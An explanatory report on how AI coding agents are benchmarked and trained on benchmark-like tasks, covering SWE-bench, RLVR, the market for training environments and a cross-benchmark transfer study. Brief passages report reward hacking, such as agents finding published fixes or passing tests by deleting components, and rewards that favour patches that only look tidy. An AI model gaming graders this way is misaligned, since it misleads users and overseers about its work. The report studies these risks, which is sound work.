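# Training AI agents toward benchmarks, and the gap between their scores and their performance in real work

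## What does an agent benchmark score measure, and what counts as field performance?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It runs a command, reads the output, edits a file, and continues until it submits a result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic check for each, and the agent's score is the percentage of tasks that pass. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers and forecasters use them to compare models. Much of this testing involves software, because a computer can check a program by running it.

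People also read the scores as estimates of how much real work an agent could take over, but the scores are much harder to interpret that way. An agent that scores 60% on a set of programming tasks will not necessarily finish 60% of a company's programming jobs. Developers also train agents on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which may raise the agents' scores more than their usefulness.

An agent benchmark tests a model together with its harness (many engineers say "scaffold"), the program that writes the opening instructions, sets which tools the model may call, runs those calls and returns the results. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple harness that the research institute uses to run the programming benchmark of that name. The model gets a description of the problem, a command line and two tools for editing files. After each action, it sees the output and a reminder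 of its remaining budget. It works inside a container, an isolated software environment, with no network connection, so it cannot look up the answer online.

Harnesses greatly affect scores. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one task set with an early retrieval-based harness and 28.3% with a harness called CodeR. Some harnesses also generate several solutions and pick one, which raises both the score and the cost. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, recommend looking at the single-attempt score because it is closest to what a user of a coding tool gets.

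The automatic check is called the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes graders that run code, graders that ask another model to apply a written rubric, and human graders. Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a good answer that takes an unexpected form. In Anthropic's example, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking task and failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer.

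Chance also affects scores, because the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. Published pass rates usually describe success on a single attempt, but someone who wants the same job done correctly every day needs an agent that succeeds repeatedly.

### One task from start to finish

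The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), built from the history of twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub. When users of these projects find a bug, they report it in an issue. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then discarded cases that would not install or run properly, which left 2,294 tasks.

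One task that OpenAI singles out as a good one comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. The issue text describes a crash in the function kernS on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1) and includes the few lines of code that trigger it. The error message indicates that the program tried to use a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this text and the whole SymPy repository as it was just before a human programmer fixed the bug. It has to find the function, work out the cause and edit the code without seeing the tests that will decide the result.

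After the agent finishes, the grading program installs a fresh copy of SymPy at the same commit, adds the hidden tests and then applies the agent's edits. Some tests failed before the fix and must now pass. Here there is one, a single line asserting that kernS applied to (2\*x)/(x-1) returns that expression, which crashes before the fix. Other tests passed before and must still pass, to check that the fix hasn't broken something else. The agent gets credit only if every test of both kinds passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but makes one of the other tests fail scores zero.

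In the median SWE-bench task, according to Jimenez and colleagues, the issue is 140 words long, the repository has some 400,000 lines, and the human solution changes about 15 lines in one function. A correct solution must make one failing test pass without breaking 51 others. Part of the difficulty is finding the right lines to change. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

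Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers screen the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three developers reviewing each one. In 2024 it released the 500 tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Most of the scores that companies have quoted since then are from this version. According to Anthropic, models' scores on it rose from 40% to over 80% within a year.

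Brand and Denain examined those 500 tasks. The screeners had judged that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, and nearly half of all the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A near-perfect score is therefore good evidence that an agent can repair small, clearly described faults in well-known Python code, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new feature or handle a request from a colleague who has not yet decided what she wants.

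Terminal-Bench, the other widely used benchmark for coding agents, gives the agent a written instruction and a prepared computer instead of a bug report. In one early task, which Epoch AI quotes, the agent has to fit two peaks in a laser measurement of graphene and write the numbers to a file. A test script then checks whether the agent carried out the instruction, and the agent passes only if every test succeeds, as Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* and the UK AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* both describe.

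### The same parts as training material

The SymPy task has an instruction, a workspace and a grader, as does a reinforcement-learning environment, which developers use to train agents by trial and error. Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that supply them. They describe a repository at a specific commit with failing tests as a standard example of an environment, and they list training and benchmarking as two uses of the same product. An employee of one start-up estimated that demand for training was perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks.

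The training method goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly documented language model. Developers had earlier used a second model, trained on human preferences, to score each answer. *Tulu 3* replaced that second model with a function that checks whether the answer is correct. The quantity that training tries to maximise is, on average over the model's answers,

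v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where v is the checker's score for answer y to task x. The KL term measures how far the trained model π has drifted from the model it started as, π_ref, and β sets how heavily drift counts against it.

*Tulu 3* used an older algorithm to do the maximising. A popular alternative, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), is easier to understand because it compares attempts at the same task with one another, such as eight attempts at the SymPy bug.

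1. The grader runs the tests on each attempt and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Say that two attempts pass.
2. The average score of the group is 2/8, or 0.25. Each successful attempt is 0.75 above it and each failed attempt 0.25 below.
3. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the steps in the two successful attempts become more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. (GRPO first rescales the differences by the spread of the scores in the group.)
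4. The process repeats with other tasks, many thousands of times.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

In this procedure, the model learns only from the grader's verdict and never sees a correct repair, so training favours whatever passes the tests. If no test checks length or readability, a clumsy patch that passes receives the same reward as an elegant one.

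A benchmark's format is easy to turn into training material. Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench with 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects. These examples paired issues with solutions but weren't required to include tests. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), SWE-Gym later turned GitHub issues into workspaces with runnable code and tests, and SWE-smith planted artificial bugs in real projects to produce tens of thousands of tasks. Benchmark and training tasks therefore differ mainly in whether the developer publishes the score or uses it to update the model.

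### From a score to useful work

Field performance is what agents achieve in real work, measured by output that the work's owner accepts, time saved, or value produced. A benchmark score can fail to carry over to the field in three ways: the agent may do worse on fresh tasks of the same kind, the owner may reject work that passes the tests, and accepted work may not save time or produce value.

A model may have seen the published tasks, or close relatives of them, during training. SWE-bench draws on public code, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated". *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) checked for this by running agents on newly collected issues. The best result was 19.25%, at a time when leading agents reported over 60% on SWE-bench Verified. The two figures are not directly comparable,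 because human screening had removed unclear tasks from the older set, and the newer tasks may also be harder. A fairer comparison is within the new set, where the best agent solved 22.96% of issues from projects that SWE-bench had used and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. Familiarity with particular projects seems to have helped, but by much less than the gap between the two benchmarks.

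Even an honest pass on a fresh task shows only that a change satisfies the tests. A project's owner also cares whether the change follows the project's conventions, whether the next programmer will understand it, and whether it breaks something that no test covers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches, after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own judgments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor normally would. An agent may do better than its score when a person gives it feedback.

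Accepted work saves time only if getting it from the agent takes less time than doing the job oneself. Let t be the time a developer needs alone, r the time she spends instructing the agent and checking its result, and p the chance that the result is good enough. If a failed attempt is worthless and she then starts again herself, the job takes r + (1 − p)t on average, which is less than t only when p is greater than r/t. For an hour-long job and an agent that succeeds half the time, the average is 50 minutes if instructing and checking take 20 minutes. If they take 40, the average is 70 minutes, ten more than she needs alone. A maintainer who knows the code thoroughly has a small t, which makes it hardest for an agent to save her time.

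In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025), METR's Joel Becker suggests that agents might have to be right 95 to 99% of the time before developers could accept their work with little checking. That figure is his conjecture. He also points out that the parts of a job are connected. If an agent can do the first part quickly but not the second, and the second requires knowing how the first was done, developers may sensibly do both themselves. Time saved is also only a stand-in for value, since a team can finish more changes without shipping a better product.

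Benchmark scores and field results diverged in early 2025. The best models at the time could resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, according to METR. But METR also ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real issues in their own projects, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each issue. The developers took 19% longer on the issues where AI was allowed.

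## How do benchmarks influence what agents are trained on?

A benchmark can affect an agent's training in four ways. Most directly, its problems and solutions can end up in the training data. Developers can also build new tasks in the same format, adjust the harness and prompts until the score rises, or use the score to decide which training recipe to keep. Research teams try to keep a benchmark's own problems and solutions out of their data, but they describe the other three practices openly. The fullest accounts come from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, three projects that published their training tasks for coding agents.

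### Keeping the benchmark's own items out

Open training projects exclude whole repositories to keep SWE-bench's published problems out of their training data. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) took their tasks from eleven Python repositories that SWE-bench does not use. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) collected 8,135 tasks and set aside 3,557 that came from SWE-bench's repositories. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) excluded the twelve SWE-bench repositories from the start.

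Excluding repositories protects only the new data. All three teams began with Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model that Alibaba had already trained on a great deal of code, and they could not remove what it had learned. Even with those repositories excluded, a model can train on thousands of bug reports with hidden tests, the same format SWE-bench uses, and become very practised at that one kind of job.

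### Building new tasks in the same format

Pan and colleagues ran SWE-bench's extraction script on 358 other repositories. It produced 64,689 candidate tasks, each with an issue, a snapshot of the code and some tests, but no environment in which to run the code. They therefore picked eleven projects, installed the software these depend on partly by hand, and used SWE-bench's validation script to confirm that the human fix made more tests pass. After about 200 hours of human work they had 2,438 tasks, close to the 2,294 in SWE-bench.

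They then had two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempt the tasks, kept 491 runs that passed the tests, and trained Qwen to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Qwen's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Jain and Yang's teams also used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, but the tests still determine which behaviour it learns. Commercial laboratories use both methods, and ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a newsletter investigation of the trade in training data, cites conflicting evidence on which contributes more to recent models.

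SWE-Gym was limited by its need for human-written issues and tests. Jain and colleagues worked from commits, the individual changes that programmers save to a project, most of which have neither. Where tests were missing, they generated them automatically. They then gave a model the failing tests and had it write the issue text, because real bug reports often include a failing test and its error message. Models trained on 400 runs with this artificial text scored 27.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% with real issues. With the full set of runs, the largest model reached 34.4%.

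Yang and colleagues reversed the procedure. They got a project working and then damaged it, keeping each change that broke at least one test and asking a model to write a bug report for it. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects, cost $1,360 and took one author about 20 hours. Their model, fine-tuned on 5,016 successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.2%, the best result at the time for a model with openly available weights.

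Later pipelines cover more repositories, programming languages and types of task. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) draws on 5,200 repositories, and *CodeMidas* (2026) lists one pipeline that covers 20 programming languages, while SWE-smith covered only Python. *SETA* (2026) applies the approach of the earlier bug-fixing projects to terminal work. It turns material from many sources into command-line tasks with automatic checks, then adjusts each task's difficulty or setting according to how well the model in training performs on it.

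Commercial developers build similar environments. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes one pipeline that collects real software issues with their pull requests and another that synthesises terminal tasks. These match the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The resemblance alone does not prove that the developer was trying to raise its benchmark scores, since customers also want agents that fix bugs and use a command line. Developers who need thousands of gradable programming tasks also have a practical reason to settle on the same format, because a merged pull request comes with a description of the problem, a correct answer and often tests.

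Benchmarks are sometimes also used to judge whether training tasks are realistic. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model to plant bugs by showing it real fixes in reverse. It then checks whether the planted bugs are lifelike by comparing their mix of types with the mix in SWE-bench Verified, which it labels "real-world". Since so many of that benchmark's tasks come from Django, a pipeline that matched it perfectly would reproduce whatever is unusual about that project.

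### Tuning the harness and choosing the recipe

A team can raise its score by changing only the harness around the model. Many early harnesses for SWE-bench led the model through fixed stages: find the faulty file, edit it, then choose among several candidate patches. This suits a benchmark of small repairs, but Pan and colleagues warn that such workflows may not generalise to new types of issue. They also found that models did consistently worse on their own set of tasks, SWE-Gym, than on SWE-bench. They suspected that models and harnesses had overfitted to SWE-bench's particular tasks, though they noted that SWE-Gym included some very complicated projects.

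The choice of harness can then affect what the model learns. Yang and colleagues used a harness called SWE-agent because, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was the top open-source entry on SWE-bench at the time. They trained their model on SWE-agent runs with a limit of 75 steps and tested it in SWE-agent with the same limit, so it might not have performed the same in a different tool.

The same team used scores on SWE-bench Verified to decide what their training data should contain, though the data included no benchmark items. They planted bugs in four basic ways: a model introduced a fault on request, a model rewrote a function from its description alone, a program altered the code by fixed rules, or a model undid a past pull request. They trained a small model on each kind separately. The model trained on undone pull requests scored 9.2%, compared with 8.8% for rewritten functions, 8.6% for rule-based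 changes and 5.7% for requested faults. The team had expected undone pull requests to do best because those tasks are the most like SWE-bench. For the final model, they collected extra runs on undone pull requests and rewritten functions.

Some of this selection is based on luck. The top three scores differ by less than their margins of error, about 1.7 points each. Suppose a team tries ten equally good recipes, and each measured score varies around the true one with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 2.6 points above the true one, and the extra points will disappear on a fresh test. A team can avoid this by choosing the recipe on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

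### Why the grader determines what the model learns

All these projects used tests to decide which attempts a model should learn from, but there are many things programmers care about that tests don't measure. For example, suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty. It should return zero, and a hidden test checks for that. One attempt adds a line at the top that returns zero for an empty list. Another copies the whole function into a new branch, adding forty lines with meaningless variable names. Both pass the test and earn the same reward.

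A reward for passing tests doesn't measure readability, but training on it can still make a model's code more or less readable. Suppose the model writes clear patches half the time and clumsy ones the other half. If both kinds pass 25% of the time, half of the successes are clear, and training doesn't push the mix either way. If clumsy patches pass 30% of the time and clear ones 20%, perhaps because the clumsy ones contain more defensive code, then 60% of the successes are clumsy, and training makes the model write clumsy patches more often. If clear patches pass more often, training makes the code clearer. The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows the change in either direction.

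Environment builders know about this problem. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories told Barber and Denain that grading is hard because many solutions may pass the unit tests but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Their interviewees worried even more about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. A coding agent might search for the published solution, or find the real fix in the project's later history if the builder forgot to remove it. One founder said that a robust grader takes "many many iterations".

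Developers can also widen what the grader checks. The slide-making environment in *GLM-5* verifies the layout of the slides, and according to ChinaTalk, data suppliers hire consultants and designers to write rubrics for what makes a good presentation. A rubric can reward clarity or good taste if an expert can describe them well enough for a program or another model to grade. Building such graders costs more than running existing tests, which gives developers another reason to train on tasks like those in SWE-bench.

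### Sutskever's and Karpathy's arguments

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, used developers' freedom to choose training environments to explain why models that do so well on hard tests seem to have so little economic effect. He made the argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In pre-training, the first stage of building a model, developers use all the text they can get, so they hardly need to choose. In reinforcement learning, they have to decide which environments to make. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing environments, and he thought these teams take inspiration from evaluations, often inadvertently, because they want the model to score well at release.

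He then added a second premise, that models generalise poorly from their training. His explanation needs both premises. If models generalised well, an agent trained on benchmark-like bugs would get better at programming in general, and the choice of environments would matter much less. If the environments covered every kind of real work, poor generalisation would do little harm.

Sutskever illustrated the second premise by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said current models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate more.

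The comparison makes the claim intuitive, but it doesn't separate practice from talent. A student who does very well after 100 hours is probably gifted, and Sutskever credited her with an "it" factor that he did not define. The first student may have a worse career because she had less talent, in which case the 10,000 hours did no harm and may even have helped. Testing the claim about models would require training a model on narrow tasks and measuring whether that same model gets better at other work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) is one such experiment. Sutskever was also cautious about his account, saying that it could explain a lot but offering an alternative, that reinforcement learning itself makes models too single-minded.

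Patel saw two possible remedies. Developers could keep adding environments until they cover taste and judgment as well as competition problems, or they could look for a training method that lets agents apply skills learned in one environment to others. If the first remedy works, closing the gap between scores and usefulness will mainly take money and effort. Sutskever's emphasis on generalisation implies that adding environments would not be enough.

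Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his December 2025 blog post *2025 LLM Year in Review* that he had lost trust in benchmarks that year because they "are almost by construction verifiable environments and are therefore immediately susceptible to RLVR" (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Benchmark publishers want a cheap and consistent way to mark answers, and RLVR needs the same kind of marking program. Karpathy added that a weaker form of this training uses synthetic data, as in SWE-smith, where a model imitates successful runs on artificial tasks. He wrote that laboratory teams "inevitably" construct environments close to the benchmarks, which he called benchmaxxing.

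Sutskever describes teams that drift toward the evaluations while trying to build a good product, whereas Karpathy describes teams that deliberately use a well-understood technique to raise scores. Neither offered measurements of how much training at the large laboratories follows benchmarks. Karpathy's premise about verifiability is easy to confirm, since three research groups converted SWE-bench's format into training data within about two years of its release. Outsiders still largely have to infer how much the leading companies do the same, because the companies publish little about their training mix.

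### The market for environments

Sales of environments give some indication of what the laboratories want. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Their interviewees described contracts of six or seven figures a quarter and prices of $200 to $2,000 for a typical task. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of Slack at around $300,000. By comparison, the planted bugs in SWE-smith cost a few cents each.

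Some of these products are openly related to benchmarks. Prime Intellect pays outside programmers bounties to build environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. Scale, a large data supplier, offers a training set called Terminal Bench in its catalogue, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*. The set contains hard command-line tasks with automatic verifiers. Another set contains freelance work in areas such as graphic design, animation and game development. According to the catalogue, it is meant for training agents on such work and for "hillclimbing Scale's RLI", which means raising a model's score on the Remote Labor Index, Scale's own benchmark of freelance projects.

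Scale says it keeps these sets separate from benchmark test sets, so using them does not mean training on the test items. The products are still clear evidence that a supplier expects customers to pay for data that raises a named score. The catalogue does not identify the buyers, and a laboratory might license the Terminal Bench set just because it wants an agent that is good at the command line.

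Suppliers also apply SWE-bench's method to private code. ChinaTalk reports that they spend heavily on companies' own GitHub repositories, which contain both bugs and the engineers' fixes, so that a developer can put a bug back and check whether the model repairs it. The model is much less likely to have seen the answers in private code, which may also be messier and more typical of business software than the popular open-source libraries in SWE-bench. But the task is still to repair a known fault, which leaves out most of the conversation and planning involved in deciding what to build.

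One supplier may sell the same environment to several laboratories. Exclusive rights cost about four or five times as much, according to both ChinaTalk and Barber and Denain, and ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers have bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. If such overlap is common, it would help explain why competing companies' models tend to be good at similar things. The scale of the trade is uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates American suppliers' sales to Chinese laboratories at roughly half a billion dollars, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this estimate covers data labelling in general and that no separate figure exists for environments.

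### Training on signals from real use

Much of what labs buy has little to do with public benchmarks. Barber and Denain found that demand was growing quickly for office tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. One founder said that labs look for tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable. Coding environments were also moving away from the plain SWE-bench format toward workplaces with an issue tracker and a code editor. Several software companies have partnered with labs, including Benchling with Anthropic for biology and Shopify with OpenAI for shopping. Barber and Denain thought these companies were probably helping to create environments around their own products.

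Companies that make coding tools can also use data from their customers to build training tasks. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with two leaders of Prime Intellect, presents Cursor's model Composer One as optimised for the company's own editor. It argues that other companies should do the same, so that what they know about their work accumulates in the model's weights.

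Companies have commercial reasons to train agents on records of how customers use them. A customer who has to redo an agent's work may cancel her subscription, even if the model's published score is high. The tool's maker can see which suggestions she keeps, edits or throws away. These records cover requests that no benchmark designer would think of, including vague ones. They also belong to the company, whereas any competitor can train toward a public benchmark.

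The public evidence for training on real use is thinner than the evidence for benchmark-like training. Barber and Denain describe what Cursor can do with its data, but not how much of its training depends on it. Prime Intellect runs a platform for environments, so it gains if more companies train their own models. Training on real use also doesn't rule out the other routes, because a company can learn from its customers during training and still choose which version to release by its SWE-bench score.

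Rewards based on real use can also miss problems. If a model is rewarded when users accept its changes, it learns to produce changes that people accept, and people often accept code after a quick look. A patch that seems tidy but fails in an unusual case would earn the full reward, while a benchmark's tests might have caught the failure. An accepted patch can also make the program harder to modify six months later, after the company has recorded the acceptance as a success.

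## Which skills improve when agents train on benchmark-like tasks?

Several research teams have trained a model on one kind of task and measured it on others to test Sutskever's premise that models generalise poorly. Coding agents mostly kept their gains on new repositories and harnesses, as long as the job was still to produce something that passes automatic tests. When the job or the interface changed more than that, the gains shrank, and some skills got worse.

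### Training on 1,700 coding tasks

The most direct experiment on coding agents is *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, from October 2026. Sushant Mehta, Logan Ritchie and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, which sells training data, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Kimi K2.7 Code is an openly available coding model with about a trillion parameters. In 1,000 of the tasks, the model has to make a requested change to a real repository, as in SWE-bench. In the other 700, it has to produce a specified result in a working computer environment, as in Terminal-Bench.

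The task specifications list separate requirements, such as edge cases, exact function names, output formats and things that must not change, and hidden tests check each one. A mined GitHub issue, by contrast, may describe only a crash. The team reports that it did not choose the tasks to raise any benchmark score and that none of them overlaps with its evaluation benchmarks.

The model went through the set about once, with eight attempts at each task, for about 13,800 attempts in total. The team used reinforcement learning alone, without first showing the model successful runs to imitate. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The algorithm, GSPO, works like GRPO but bases each update on the probability of a whole attempt instead of the probabilities of its individual words.

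### How the reward works

The reward for one attempt is

R = G · (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N

where N is the number of checks on the requested behaviour and each F is the result of one check, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. G is a gate. It equals 1 if every test of the program's existing behaviour still passes and 0 if any of them fails. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25. An attempt that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns nothing. Terminal tasks have no existing behaviour to protect, so their reward is simply the fraction of checks that pass.

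Partial credit matters because, as with GRPO, a group of attempts teaches the model nothing if all eight earn the same reward. If the reward is pass or fail and each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of that is

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

This is 43% for a task that the model solves 10% of the time, 66% at a solve rate of 5%, and 85% at 2%, about the lowest solve rate that the environment builders in Barber and Denain's interviews would accept.

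Suppose eight attempts at a 12-check task satisfy 3, 6, 6, 6, 9, 9, 9 and 12 checks, and the attempt that satisfies all 12 breaks an existing test. Under pass/fail grading, all eight fail. Under the partial-credit rule, their rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, which average 0.5. Training then makes the three attempts with nine checks more likely and the attempt with three less likely. It most strongly discourages the attempt that satisfies all 12, although a human reviewer might have found that one the easiest to repair.

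Training on very hard tasks may make a model perform worse. In a simplified experiment on reinforcement fine-tuning, *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) found that the difficulty of the training tasks made little difference to test results until the model solved fewer than 5% of them. Below that level, its pass rate on the test data dropped sharply.

The rule has weaknesses. Because it counts tests, a requirement with sixteen tests weighs sixteen times as much as a requirement with one. It also gives 0.92 to an attempt that passes 11 of 12 checks, which a benchmark would mark as a failure. The rule therefore still rewards the model for finishing the job, but the incentive is much weaker than under the benchmark's all-or-nothing scoring.

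### Gains on six benchmarks

The team then compared the original model with the trained one on six benchmarks, allowing one attempt per task. SWE-Bench Pro resembles the original SWE-bench but has harder problems that require changes to several files. DeepSWE requires adding new features, and its tasks cover 91 repositories and five programming languages. Its reference solutions add 668 lines on average, while the median SWE-bench solution changes about 15. SWE-Marathon requires building whole systems, such as a working copy of a software product, and experts estimate that some of its tasks would take a person up to 400 hours.

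| Benchmark | Tasks | What was new to the model | Before (%) | After (%) | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Only the tasks themselves | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Harness | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
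| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Harder tasks, open internet | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Multi-hour projects, harness | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 appeared after the team had collected its training tasks, so their tasks cannot have leaked into the training data. Two of the six benchmarks used harnesses the model had never trained in: Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Claude Code for SWE-Marathon. The other four used a harness much like the simple command-line loop from training. Only SWE-Marathon tested agents over a longer time span than the training tasks, with limits of up to ten hours.

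The gains do not shrink steadily with distance from the training format. The model gained 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two closest benchmarks. The median run also fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, so the model is unlikely to have improved just by working longer.

Several of these results are weak on their own. The gain on SWE-Marathon is the most interesting because its projects are much longer, but it is an increase from one solved task to five out of 20, which could be due to chance. The intervals for SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE also extend just below zero. When the results are pooled across five independent benchmarks (counting Terminal-Bench 3 and its corrected version, Terminal-Bench 4, as one), the probability of so large a difference by chance is below 0.001. For the three benchmarks that appeared after the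 data collection, it is 0.004.

Those probabilities account for chance in testing, since the model might solve different tasks in another test run, but not for chance in training. The team trained the model once, and a second training run from the same starting point might have produced a better or worse model.

Two of the "before" scores are public figures. For DeepSWE, the team used the leaderboard score of 31.0%, but its own run of the same model in the same harness scored only 26.5%. Using the higher score is cautious because it makes the reported gain smaller. Still, the 4.5-point difference between the two measurements is almost as large as the entire gain on SWE-Bench Pro, although that benchmark has over six times as many tasks and should vary less. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the team ran no baseline, so part of the 14.6-point gain could come from differences between its set-up and the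 outside evaluator's. The pooled result still holds when the team leaves out both benchmarks (p = 0.02).

### Near-misses and four habits

Most of the original model's 83 failures on DeepSWE were close. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 59% of failed runs passed at least 80%. The model had usually built most of a feature and missed one or two requirements. Only about one in six failed runs broke something that had worked before, so partial credit had more to correct than the gate did.

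Near-misses also help explain how a little training can raise a score so much. Suppose a specification has 20 requirements and the model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It meets all 20 in 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). If training raises the chance to 97%, it meets all 20 in 54% of attempts, and a benchmark that requires all 20 shows an 18-point gain. That gain is the relevant measure for an agent that works unattended, because an unfinished feature may be useless. A developer who reviews the code and can add the missing requirement herself benefits much less than the score suggests.

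For the same reason, the gains are limited evidence of greater ability. The study cites earlier work arguing that, on reasoning problems, much of the improvement from this kind of training comes from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. That explanation fits well with a model that already passes 86% of the tests in its failed runs.

The team read pairs of runs in which the original model failed a task and the trained model solved it. They describe four differences in behaviour and link each to a property of the training tasks.

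One improvement was that the trained model kept track of the entire specification. A task based on FastAPI, a tool for building web services, listed 20 requirements. The 18th was a component with two built-in functions, get_stats and reset_stats. The original model wrote both functions but placed them outside the component. It passed 121 of 137 tests, and the other 16 failed because the functions were not where the specification required. The trained model passed all 137. The team attributes the change to checking each requirement separately, since an attempt that misses one loses part of its reward even when no attempt in the group is perfect.

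The trained model also chose its own tests differently. Another task required default parameter values to work for functions with and without names. The original model's code handled only functions without names, and all the tests it wrote covered only those. The trained model first tested the named example from the specification, then tried several unusual forms. Because a model can't see the tests in its training tasks, it will often miss cases they cover if it checks only what it has built.

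The team links the gate to greater care in preserving existing behaviour. In one task, the model had to stop parts of a web page from jumping around as it loaded, while keeping the page's visible content. The original model succeeded partly by deleting two components. The trained model wrote down what had to stay before editing, and it kept both components.

The last difference is in how the models test their work when a task gives them nothing to check it against. On a two-dimensional physics simulation, the original model simplified the problem to one dimension and then tested its program on data built from the same simplification. The trained model chose an exact solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as a test. In a SWE-Marathon task that required a decompressor, it first wrote a compressor so that it could compress files and check whether the decompressor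 restored them. None of the training tasks came with a reference solution, so the model had to produce its own evidence that an answer was correct.

The way the team chose these cases limits what they prove. If one model fails a task and another solves it, the successful run will always contain something the failed run lacked. To show that a habit became more common, the team would have to count how often it appears in a random sample of tasks, including tasks that both models failed and tasks that only the original model solved.

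The links to the training tasks are also hypotheses. Hidden tests and missing reference solutions are common in coding environments, as the team points out, so they can't easily explain why this training changed behaviour when the model's earlier training had not. The listed requirements and the partial-credit reward are more unusual. Training the same model on the same tasks with a pass/fail reward would show how much they matter, but the team reported no such run.

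The study measured outcomes only with automatic grading, so it doesn't show whether the trained model's code became easier or harder to maintain. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in finding that a small set of expert-written tasks produces broad gains. The team reduced the risk of bias by deciding in advance which version of the model would be final and by publishing pass counts, including those that weaken its case. No independent group has repeated the experiment yet.

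### Office work that improved coding

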